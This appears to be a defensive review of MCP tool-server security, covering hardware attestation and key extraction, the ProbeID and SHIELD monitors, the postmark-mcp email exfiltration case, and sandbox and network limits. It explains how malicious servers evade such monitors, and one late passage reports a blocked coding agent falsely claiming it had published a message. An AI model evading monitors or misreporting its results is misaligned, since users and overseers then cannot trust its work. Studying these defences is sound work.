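The gate blocked more attacks when it required more recent evidence. When it accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attack in which the program changed between the check and the call. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of them, and at 5 seconds it blocked none. Those percentages depend on the delays the researchers chose, but the age limit matters more generally, because a gate that accepts day-old evidence could accept a replaced program for up to a day.

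Running fresh checks instead of using stored results also raised the number of verifier calls from 27 to 210, although slower normal requests took only about 7% longer. In the first experiment, the 95th-percentile response time was 15.3 milliseconds with the full design and 12.2 with OAuth alone, an increase of 25.7%. Each figure comes from 40 requests, so it depends heavily on the slowest two or three. The design that attested only at connection took 17.3 milliseconds despite doing less than the full design, which suggests that these differences are partly noise.

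The main experiments simulated the attestation, and a separate test used a software imitation of a security chip. The results therefore support the gate's logic, but they don't show how secure real attestation hardware is or how much time it would add. Ding and colleagues describe the work as a prototype that isn't ready for production.

### What a successful hardware check proves

If the evidence is fresh and the keys are safe, a successful check proves that a genuine processor loaded code with the expected measurement. This gives users of a remote server roughly the same assurance that a pinned hash gives users of a local one, because the operator can't replace the measured code without changing the evidence. A TEE can also prevent the operator from reading users' data in memory, if the measured program doesn't expose it.

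Like a pin, the check doesn't prove that the code is benign. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would pass if its hash were the reference value.

The server's evidence also doesn't cover outside services. A weather server may send the user's location to another company to get a forecast. A reviewer may be able to see from the code which company receives the location, but the evidence doesn't show what that company does with it. ACLE-MCP can restrict a call to approved outside services, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for services that the operator declares or whose traffic the system can control.

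### Whether the hardware keys are safe

Anyone who obtains a processor's attestation key can sign false evidence. Researchers have recently done this on hardware from both Intel and AMD.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were officially listed as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could forge reports for software that had no hardware protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI processors while running the work unprotected. The attack requires physical access to a machine, as SecurityWeek also reports, but the equipment cost less than $1,000.

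Intel responded that its technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel names its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD also considers such attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with an update. The researchers say users must make sure they trust their cloud provider.

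Intel's position is reasonable for a company that rents machines in a large, guarded data centre. It is much less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a stranger's MCP server, because the stranger may own the machine and have full physical access to it. A dishonest operator would need to attack only one machine, because a key extracted from it can sign false reports for software running on others.

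Some services that rely on TEEs have begun to verify that the hardware is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors in secure locations. Both make this attack harder for a dishonest operator, but the user then has to trust whoever runs the data centre or compiles the list of processors, as well as the manufacturer.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys, using only software and without needing physical access. Milan is the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker who has the secret can forge a valid report for any version of the processor's firmware.

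AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* notice describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD dealt with in 2021, and states that this step doesn't work on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin quote a reply from an AMD expert, who saw no reason to act on the second step because it depends on the first.

AMD's answer is right for a machine that runs the newer firmware. But Shen and Qin assume the operator can reinstall old firmware, a normal assumption for technology meant to protect users from the operator. Remote users rely on the attestation report to confirm that the firmware is new, and this attack makes it possible to forge that report. An update therefore protects users only if they trust the operator to have kept it installed.

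A verifier could instead reject all Milan processors, since AMD's certificates distinguish between processor families. That would also exclude honest operators who still use them.

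## ProbeID: comparing a tool's answers with a trusted record

Hardware attestation can show which code a remote server loaded, but only if the operator has suitable hardware and lets users check it. Users can compare a server's answers with earlier ones without the operator's help. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs and later checks whether a tool with the same name or description still gives the same answers.

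ProbeID tests tools in a similar way to earlier audits of language models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the output of the original models. In summer 2024, the output of 11 of the 31 services they tested differed from that of the originals. ProbeID can also choose among tools with identical descriptions.

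### From recorded answers to a decision

ProbeID works in five steps:

1. When a user admits a trusted tool, ProbeID generates test inputs, called probes, from the tool's schema. It stores up to several hundred probes with the tool's answers.
2. Before a later use, it draws a secret random sample of the stored probes and sends it to every candidate, meaning every tool that might be the trusted one.
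3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request IDs, and puts the fields in a standard order.
4. It measures how far each candidate's answers are from the record.
5. It picks the nearest candidate, but abstains if even that one is too far from the record or if the two nearest are too close to each other.

If there is only one candidate, ProbeID just checks whether it is close enough to the record. If ProbeID abstains, the host can ask the user or fall back on the tools' descriptions, though the fallback has none of ProbeID's guarantees.

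The distance between two single values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. For answers with several fields, it is the average over the fields, and a missing field counts as 1. If a unit converter returns five fields and a candidate gets only the converted value wrong, its answer's distance is 1/5, or 0.2. ProbeID measures the status (success or failure) and any observed change in stored data in the same way. It combines the three distances *a*, *b* and *c* as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), which is above zero if any of them is.

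A candidate's overall distance is its average distance across the probes. If the faulty converter alters 80% of conversions, its expected distance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

### How many probes are enough

The number of probes needed depends mainly on the margin, γ, which is the gap between the genuine tool's expected distance from the record and the closest wrong candidate's. If the genuine converter always matches its record and the faulty one is the closest wrong candidate, γ is 0.16.

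Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes, *m*, satisfies

*m* > (2/γ²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ),

where *n* is the number of original tools, *k* is the number of impostors and δ is the risk of error that the user accepts.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. The chance that one candidate's measured distance is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²). Multiplying this by the number of candidates bounds the chance that any measurement is that far off. If every error is smaller than γ/2, the genuine tool still has the smallest measured distance. Setting ε to γ/2 and the total risk to δ, then solving for *m*, gives the bound.

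For a 5% risk of error (δ = 0.05), the bound gives:

| Candidates | Margin γ | Probes per candidate | Calls to all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 48 | 432 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 66 | 5,940 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1,178 | 10,602 |

Ten times as many candidates need only 18 more probes each, because the number of probes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A margin one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many probes, because the margin is squared. A user can't know the margin in advance, since it depends on what the impostor changes.

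These figures are for a forced choice, but ProbeID can also abstain. Guaranteeing a decision then takes four times as many probes, or 189 in the first row. The 5% is the chance that ProbeID both decides and is wrong, so if it decided in only one case in ten, up to half of its decisions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound requires independent probes, which means that ProbeID must draw them at random and one answer must not affect the next. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds to a running total on each call. When they reused the same session, even the genuine counter did not match its own record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time when they started a fresh copy for each set of probes, although the theorem does not cover that case either.

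Tools that send or delete things also need a sandbox, because each probe is a real call. Without one, testing an email tool with 48 probes would send 48 emails. Users can set up a sandbox for a local server, but for a remote server they depend on the operator to provide a test version.

The genuine tool also has to be among the candidates. Often it isn't, because the host has only one server under a trusted name and an intruder may have replaced it. A weaker guarantee then applies. With 512 probes and a genuine tool that always matches its record, ProbeID refuses a replacement with at least 95% probability if the replacement's expected distance is above about 0.12. With seven probes, the threshold would be above 1, the largest possible distance, so there is no guarantee.

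Finally, the record has to be sound. If someone recorded it from a compromised tool, ProbeID will accept the compromised behaviour and may reject the repaired version.

The probes must also stay secret. An impostor that answers correctly on 90% of inputs has about a 43% chance of passing eight random probes (0.9⁸) and less than a 1% chance of passing 48, but one that knows the probes can answer them all correctly and misbehave on everything else. A remote operator sees every probe, so repeated checks gradually reveal the stored set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an operator who learns from earlier checks.

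### Choosing among tools with identical descriptions

The main experiment used recorded answers from 402 tools. In each of 450 cases, impostors copied the genuine tool's description but changed the values in its answers or dropped a field. ProbeID could use at most 12 probes per case and had to pick one tool. With eight impostors, it picked the genuine tool 95.6% of the time, while methods that search descriptions did so 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing among nine tools.

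The description methods could not have done better, because all nine descriptions were the same. It is more informative to compare ProbeID with other ways of comparing answers, which Chen and colleagues did on a larger set of cases with four impostors:

| What the method compares | Unaltered recordings | Extra fields that change on every call | Random changes to a fifth of values |
|---|---|---|---|
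| ProbeID's distance | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Whether answers match exactly | 95.2% | 8.3% | 64.1% |
| The two sets of answers as a whole, adapted from the test by Gao and colleagues | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Only the type and length of each answer | 92.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| A hash of the tool's definition | 20.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |

On unaltered recordings, exact matching did as well as ProbeID's distance, and checking only the type and length of each answer was nearly as good. The impostors in this test were therefore fairly easy to detect, so the 95.6% is weak evidence of how well ProbeID would detect subtler ones. The distance is useful mainly when honest answers vary, and even then the adapted test was slightly better. Chen and colleagues accept this and present the overall procedure, not the particular distance, as their contribution. The last row confirms that a hash of the definition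 doesn't help when only the behaviour changes.

ProbeID's 20 errors in the main experiment were all ties, in which an impostor's answers matched the record on every available probe. Because ProbeID had to choose in every case, the results also don't show how little 12 probes can guarantee. When Chen and colleagues applied thresholds modelled on the theorem and allowed abstention, ProbeID decided only 69 of the 450 cases with eight impostors, all correctly.

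### Wrong values in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues then tested an agent on 16 tasks that used four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the servers with altered versions that kept the same names and descriptions. To find out which answers were wrong, they repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

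| Check before use | Probe calls | Wrong values received | Tainted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 512 probes | 126,428 | 20 | 9 of 16 |
| Exact match, up to 32 probes | 8,412 | 22 | 8 of 16 |

ProbeID blocked 102 calls to altered tools and none when the servers were genuine. In three repeated runs with the same agent and servers, the number of tainted tasks fell from 15 to 9 each time. Because there were only 16 tasks, the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

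The benchmark's own score for task success was 100% with and without the altered servers. An agent could use a wrong medical calculation and still appear to have completed its task, so users who judge a tool by task completion would not have noticed the problem.

The full check made about 96 probe calls for every call by the agent. Exact matching needed far fewer probes because the altered converters usually got one field wrong out of several. ProbeID's distance gives partial credit for the correct fields, which shrinks the margin. For the hypothetical converter with five fields, the margin is 0.16 with ProbeID's distance and 0.8 with exact matching. With nine candidates, the theorem would require 460 probes in the first case and 19 in the second. Chen and colleagues chose the 32-probe setting after seeing earlier results, so it still has to be tested on new servers.

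### The two altered tools that always passed

All the wrong values that got past the full check came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the user has stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used invented names, so both the genuine and the altered tool reported that no such matrix existed. The agent stored matrices before calling the tool, and it received wrong determinants.

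The other tool converts several quantities in one call. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a type of conversion that the altered version got wrong.

Both altered tools were at distance zero from the record, so they passed no matter how many probes ProbeID sent. The theorem doesn't apply to them because it requires a margin above zero. Someone who understood the tools could write better probes, for example by storing a matrix before asking for its determinant. But that requires knowledge that isn't in the schema, and a dishonest operator could still misbehave on other inputs.

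Rare changes are also hard to detect. In a later study, Chen and colleagues set the rules and the kinds of alteration before drawing any probes. Replacements that changed answers on about one input in twenty passed the check on 14 of 22 local tools, even with 512 probes each. A stricter rule added afterwards caught them all, but it also rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers.

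### Seven of 59 real tools changed

To see how much honest tools vary, Chen and colleagues recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers and sent the same probes eleven more times over eleven weeks. They had chosen reputable servers whose tools could be tested without changing anything, so the sample doesn't represent MCP servers in general. The version number of every server stayed the same throughout, but seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation:

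| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation | Its recommendations, from a distance of 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 | The service it queries, though the exact cause is unknown |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of error messages | An unpinned library, after a reinstall |

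The third row is an example of the dependency changes that Corelight observed. The documentation tool's answers, however, seem to have changed without any change to the program on the researchers' machine, so a lock file would not have prevented it.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. They left three more tools out of the count because the test setup had caused the apparent changes. One of those began listing an extra folder after someone renamed a folder on the test machine.

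On the final set of answers, the exact-match check refused only three of the seven changed tools, plus one of the three that had been left out. Three of the four changed tools it accepted had only one recorded probe each, too few for the check to refuse anything.

### Why a changed answer doesn't prove dishonesty

A weather tool's forecasts should change over eleven weeks, and honest developers also fix errors, add fields and reword messages. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the tools in its sample of servers by the latest versions. Legitimate changes also complicate audits of language models. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that instructions added by a provider can alter a model's text enough for a test to wrongly indicate that the provider substituted another model.

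A change is still some evidence of dishonesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 1,000 tools turn dishonest over eleven weeks in ways that alter their answers, and that the other 990 change for innocent reasons at the census rate of about 12%. Around 117 honest tools and 10 dishonest ones would then have changed, so a changed tool would have about an 8% chance of being dishonest, up from 1%. That justifies a closer look, but blocking every changed tool would mostly block honest ones.

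Changes of address raise the same problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Answers from the new address that matched the trusted record would be reassuring about the service's results, but they wouldn't rule out a takeover, because the new host could pass each call to the genuine service and keep a copy.

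ProbeID leaves the judgement about a change to people. If it refuses a legitimate update, someone has to review the new version and record its answers. If a reviewer approves an update without looking closely, a harmful change can become part of the trusted record. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that instead asks a language model whether the new behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The system also tells the model that a change is not malicious in itself. This is closer to a test of honesty, but the model can judge only the behaviour that the system observes.

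MCP's maintainers have not settled how hosts should treat such changes. The charter of the protocol's security interest group includes the question of whether a change after approval counts as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.

### A server that copies emails and answers normally

Chen and colleagues state that ProbeID cannot detect exfiltration (the secret removal of data) "that leaves responses unchanged". They did not test an email tool, but this limit implies that ProbeID would miss exfiltration by a server like postmark-mcp if the server's responses stayed the same.

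Suppose a company records the answers of an honest email tool in a sandbox. The operator then changes the tool to send a hidden copy of every message but leaves its answers unchanged. After ProbeID removes details such as message IDs, every field matches the record. The distance is 0 for every probe, so the average stays at 0 however many probes the company runs.

If this server is the only candidate, ProbeID accepts it. If the honest version is also available, the two tie, and ProbeID abstains without indicating which one copies the mail. By the same measure, the honest weather tool whose current conditions changed had the maximum distance of 1.

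Adding more email addresses or longer messages to the probes would not help, because the hidden copy never affects the answer.

ProbeID's distance includes a component for changes in stored data. If the company ran a local server in a sandbox that recorded all outgoing mail, it could add those records to the comparison, and the extra recipient would count as a difference. This would work only if the server also made the copy during the test. A remote operator could instead copy each message on its own machine, where the company has no record to compare.

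## SHIELD: monitoring servers that turn hostile after a period of good conduct

ProbeID compares a tool's answers with a record made in advance, but a monitor can instead build its record from the calls an agent makes during ordinary work. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind, called SHIELD, on simulated servers that answered honestly at first and then turned hostile. SHIELD reduced the attacks' success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%.

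### Servers that start out honest

The simulated servers passed on genuine answers from working services until the agent had made a certain number of calls, then altered them. There were 360 tasks, 90 each in financial analysis, location navigation, browser automation and repository management. The alterations fell into three families, which the study calls structural violation, semantic corruption and scope expansion. Six models worked on the tasks: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash.

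An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the false information, and as a failure if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. The researchers excluded sessions in which the agent never received an altered answer.

Without a monitor, attack success rates ranged from 60.2% against GPT-5 to 74.1% against GPT-4.1. The agents were much better at refusing to give away secrets. One of the two types of attack in the scope-expansion family succeeded at most 11.4% of the time against any model, although the other ranged from 0% against GPT-5 to 54.8% against Claude Opus 4.8. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the main danger is work that goes wrong without anyone noticing. But their result on secrets concerns information that the agent itself gives away. A server like postmark-mcp already has the email and can copy it without the agent's help.

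The SHIELD paper also concludes that the honest period makes agents less wary. It doesn't establish this, because it doesn't report how often attacks succeed when a server returns false results from the first call. Agents may believe whatever a tool returns, with or without an honest period.

### How SHIELD checks an answer

SHIELD sits between the host and the server and can make three checks on each answer before passing it on:

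1. It looks for missing content, such as an empty result from a tool that had been returning full ones.
2. It compares the answer's numbers, fields and length with those from the honest period.
3. It has a language model compare the answer with an earlier one, the user's task and the item the agent asked about.

If a check raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the answer and sends the agent an error message instead. The published success rates are based on flags from the first two checks.

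Suppose a share-price tool returns prices of $100, $101, $102, $103 and $104 during the honest period. The middle half of these prices lies between $101 and $103, a spread of $2. If SHIELD allowed prices up to three times that spread, or $6, outside this range (an invented setting), it would flag any price below $95 or above $109. It would catch a false price of $150, but it would also flag a genuine fall to $90 and miss a false price of $105.

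### Results by domain and model

The benefit varied greatly between domains:

| Domain | Attack success without SHIELD | Attack success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Browser automation | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| Location navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Repository management | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| All tasks | 69.5% | 42.7% |

Answers about code repositories are long and have many fields, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues think makes the baseline noisier and alterations harder to spot. A company that wants to monitor a source-code server should therefore expect a much smaller improvement than the average. The choice of model mattered less. With SHIELD, success rates ranged from 39.2% for o4-mini to 48.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

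SHIELD works best when an altered answer looks different from earlier ones. It reduced the success rate of one such type of attack from 87.9% to 38.3%. For another type, whose false answers looked normal, the rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%.

The same researchers designed the attacks and the monitor, and SHIELD's first check includes warning signs drawn from their catalogue of attacks. SHIELD may therefore do worse against attackers who use other methods, although the researchers set the thresholds for the second check on separate tasks.

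### Detecting withheld service without restoring it

In one of the study's nine types of attack, the server stops providing the service. This attack succeeded at least 94% of the time against every model, with or without SHIELD.

SHIELD detects the missing answers but can't supply them, because it has no other source for the data. It can only stop the task quickly and identify the server responsible. This is still useful because the agent might otherwise keep retrying, and the user might not know why. To complete the task, the user would need a second server or another trusted source for the same data.

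Because of these cases, the overall result understates how well SHIELD detects false answers. If all nine types contributed equally, the fall without this type would be from roughly 66% to 36%.

### The assumption that the early period is clean

SHIELD treats a server's first answers as honest. If the server is already giving false answers when a session starts, SHIELD learns them as normal and may later block true ones. Rostamzadeh and colleagues see an advantage for defenders in relying on early answers, because a server that behaves well to pass admission also supplies the record that can later expose it.

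But SHIELD builds a new baseline in each session, and in the study the server always changed partway through a session. The change in postmark-mcp came with a new version, which a user would normally start in a new session. SHIELD would then have built its baseline entirely from the harmful version. Storing baselines from earlier sessions would solve this problem, but harmless updates could then trigger false alarms, as they do with ProbeID.

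Even a stored baseline wouldn't have revealed the hidden copies, because postmark-mcp's answers stayed the same. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite that case as an example of the threat, but their own tasks only retrieve information and don't involve irreversible actions, such as submitting a transaction.

### Three places to watch a tool

What a monitor can detect depends on where it is:

| Place | What a monitor can observe | Would it have shown postmark-mcp's hidden copy? | Can the user watch a remote server this way? |
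|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between host and server | Tool definitions, inputs and answers | No | Yes |
| The machine that runs the server | Programs, files and network traffic | Only if the monitor could read the contents of outgoing requests | No |
| The outside service's records | What the service received and did | Yes, in Postmark's email logs | Only if the server uses the user's own account |

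SHIELD and the wrapper described in Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* both monitor the messages. The wrapper can hold suspicious answers for review and requires manual approval when a server's configuration changes. Neither would have found anything to act on in the email case.

Monitoring on the local machine can reveal more, but it could easily have missed the hidden copy too, because the server added the extra recipient to the same request that carried the genuine email to Postmark. A monitor that recorded only which network addresses the server contacted would have listed Postmark, as expected for this tool. To find the extra recipient, the monitor would have had to read the request before encryption. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that intercepts and records MCP servers' outgoing web requests. Such a record would reveal the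 copy if it included the full request.

Local monitoring can also catch a server that turns hostile later. *MCPShield* tests the server beforehand, runs it in isolation while recording what it does, and reviews its history. It stopped between 79% and 98% of rug pulls on average, depending on the model, while undefended agents stopped none. These figures aren't comparable with SHIELD's because the attacks were different.

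A remote server runs on the operator's machine. *MCPShield* notes that users can usually trace what a server does only when they host it themselves. An operator could share the server's logs, but a dishonest operator could edit them first.

The remaining place to detect the copying is the outside service, Postmark. Its logs did record the copies, so Koi's co-founder, Idan Dardikman, is too broad when he says in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that servers like this one bypass "every security control from DLP to email gateways". (DLP, or data loss prevention, is software that looks for sensitive data leaving a company.) But someone had to check the logs, and by then the email had gone. A remote operator that copied messages on its own machine would leave no trace of the copying at Postmark.

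Few existing defences cover network traffic. *MCP-DPT* (2026), an earlier study by the same research group as *TrustShiftProbe*, estimated what share of known attacks each of a set of defence products could detect, block or limit. The estimates are based on judgement rather than tests. For network-level attacks, one product scored 50% and the others scored zero.

### The fake exchange servers

A monitor that starts only when an agent calls a tool can also start too late. On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported on two MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News, the servers ran malware as soon as an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline started them. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched the malware about 18 seconds after its first launch, before the agent had called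 any tool.

SHIELD would have had no answers to check at that point, and a prompt to approve the first tool call would have come after the infection. The model couldn't have prevented it either, since the attack didn't depend on misleading the model. For the attack to work, the user only had to copy the server from GitHub and add it to the agent's settings.

The attackers' cryptocurrency addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November. That total doesn't measure the harm done by the two servers, because it counts money received rather than losses, and much of it may have come through the operation's other repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the operation had 36 repositories online, most of them for other things, such as trading bots and wallet tools. Nobody has published a number of victims.

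The usual signs of trustworthiness were also unreliable here. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be mass-produced. The servers never went through npm or PyPI, so scanners at those registries could not examine them. GitHub had removed 17 of the operation's repositories by the day of Apiiro's report.

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) describes three servers that gave attackers remote control of the user's machine. The attacker disclosed in the documentation that the servers would connect to an outside address at startup, and Korolevski suspects this was meant to make the connection look innocent.

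Protection against such servers has to be in place before the first launch. A sandbox that let the fake exchange tools contact only the exchange and the sources of their ordinary dependencies would probably have stopped the malware download. Installing a server inside the sandbox, as well as running it there, is safer because some malicious packages, including the TanStack releases, act during installation.

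### A sandbox tested on real MCP servers

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a sandbox limits the files a local server can reach. Without a sandbox, a server can usually open any file the user can, even if the host asks the user to approve each call.

The researchers searched for flaws that could lead a tool to return a file it had no business reading. They worked out which folders each tool needed, placed fake credentials outside them and ran three tests:

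| Test | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the flaw | Off | The tool reveals the fake credentials |
| Ordinary call | On | The tool works normally |
| Same attack | On | The tool does not reveal them |

The researchers confirmed 150 cases that passed all three tests. In 14 of these, the evidence was something other than credentials, such as a change to a file. They also ran the three tests on a flaw in Anthropic's Git server that could expose files outside the chosen repository, and got the required results. Release 2026.1.14 fixed that flaw.

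The tests show that an existing sandbox can contain a large number of real flaws. Huang and colleagues also conclude that this kind of isolation works reliably and doesn't disrupt normal use, but their tests can't support so strong a claim. They counted a case only if the sandbox had worked, so the count doesn't give a success rate. One successful ordinary call also doesn't show that all of a tool's functions still work.

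The servers in these tests were flawed rather than malicious, and most of the attacks were attempts to read files. Limiting file access would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the agent passed the emails to it directly.

### Limiting the network

A network limit is closer to what the email case needed. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured the effect of such limits on a coding agent's built-in tools rather than on MCP servers. They gave the agent ordinary tasks and tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions:

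| Restriction | Attack runs that caused harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, with requests to approved services allowed | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for known secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox without network access prevented all the observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. Allowing access to approved services fixed those tasks but let four attacks through, because the agent sent secrets to a service on the approved list. Singh and Srinivasa therefore distinguish permission to contact a service ("destination authorization") from permission to send it particular data ("payload authorization").

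Postmark-mcp would have been a problem for the same reason. A network limit that let the email tool work would have had to allow requests to Postmark, and the hidden copy was part of one of those requests. To catch it, a rule would also have had to compare the request's recipients with the ones the agent had specified.

Rules about content can be hard to write. In a separate test, Singh and Srinivasa allowed a message to leave only if it exactly matched one of four approved texts. The rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different form. A more tolerant version blocked only the attacks. After each refusal under the strict rule, the agent claimed that it had published the message, so users would have needed the monitor's log to learn that it hadn't.

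These numbers are all small and come from repeated runs of the same tasks with one model, so they are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for measuring it.

### False alarms, privacy and delay

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest answers on average, ranging from 1.0% to 15.5% depending on the type of attack that came later in the session. These false alarms came before the attack, so the variation probably reflects differences between the tasks.

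Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the 7.7% false-alarm rate low, but an agent that received 15 honest answers would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923¹⁵) if false alarms were independent. Each could interrupt a legitimate task.

Monitoring the local machine can be worse if nobody adjusts the rules. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a standard program for detecting suspicious activity on a computer flagged every attack but also every harmless session, so its alerts could not distinguish between them. Its default rules were meant for ordinary servers, and the normal behaviour of Claude's command-line program triggered them.

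Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. A monitor that checks outgoing email for hidden recipients can also read the messages, and its logs may be worth stealing. For this check, it could store only the recipients. SHIELD's third check gives a language model the tool's answer and the user's task. If another company runs that model, that company receives the data too.

The first two checks take only milliseconds, but the third has to wait for the language model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest running it in the background so it doesn't delay the agent. The agent could then act on a false answer before the check finishes. That may be acceptable when the agent is collecting information for a draft, but it should wait for the result before sending a payment or deleting a file.
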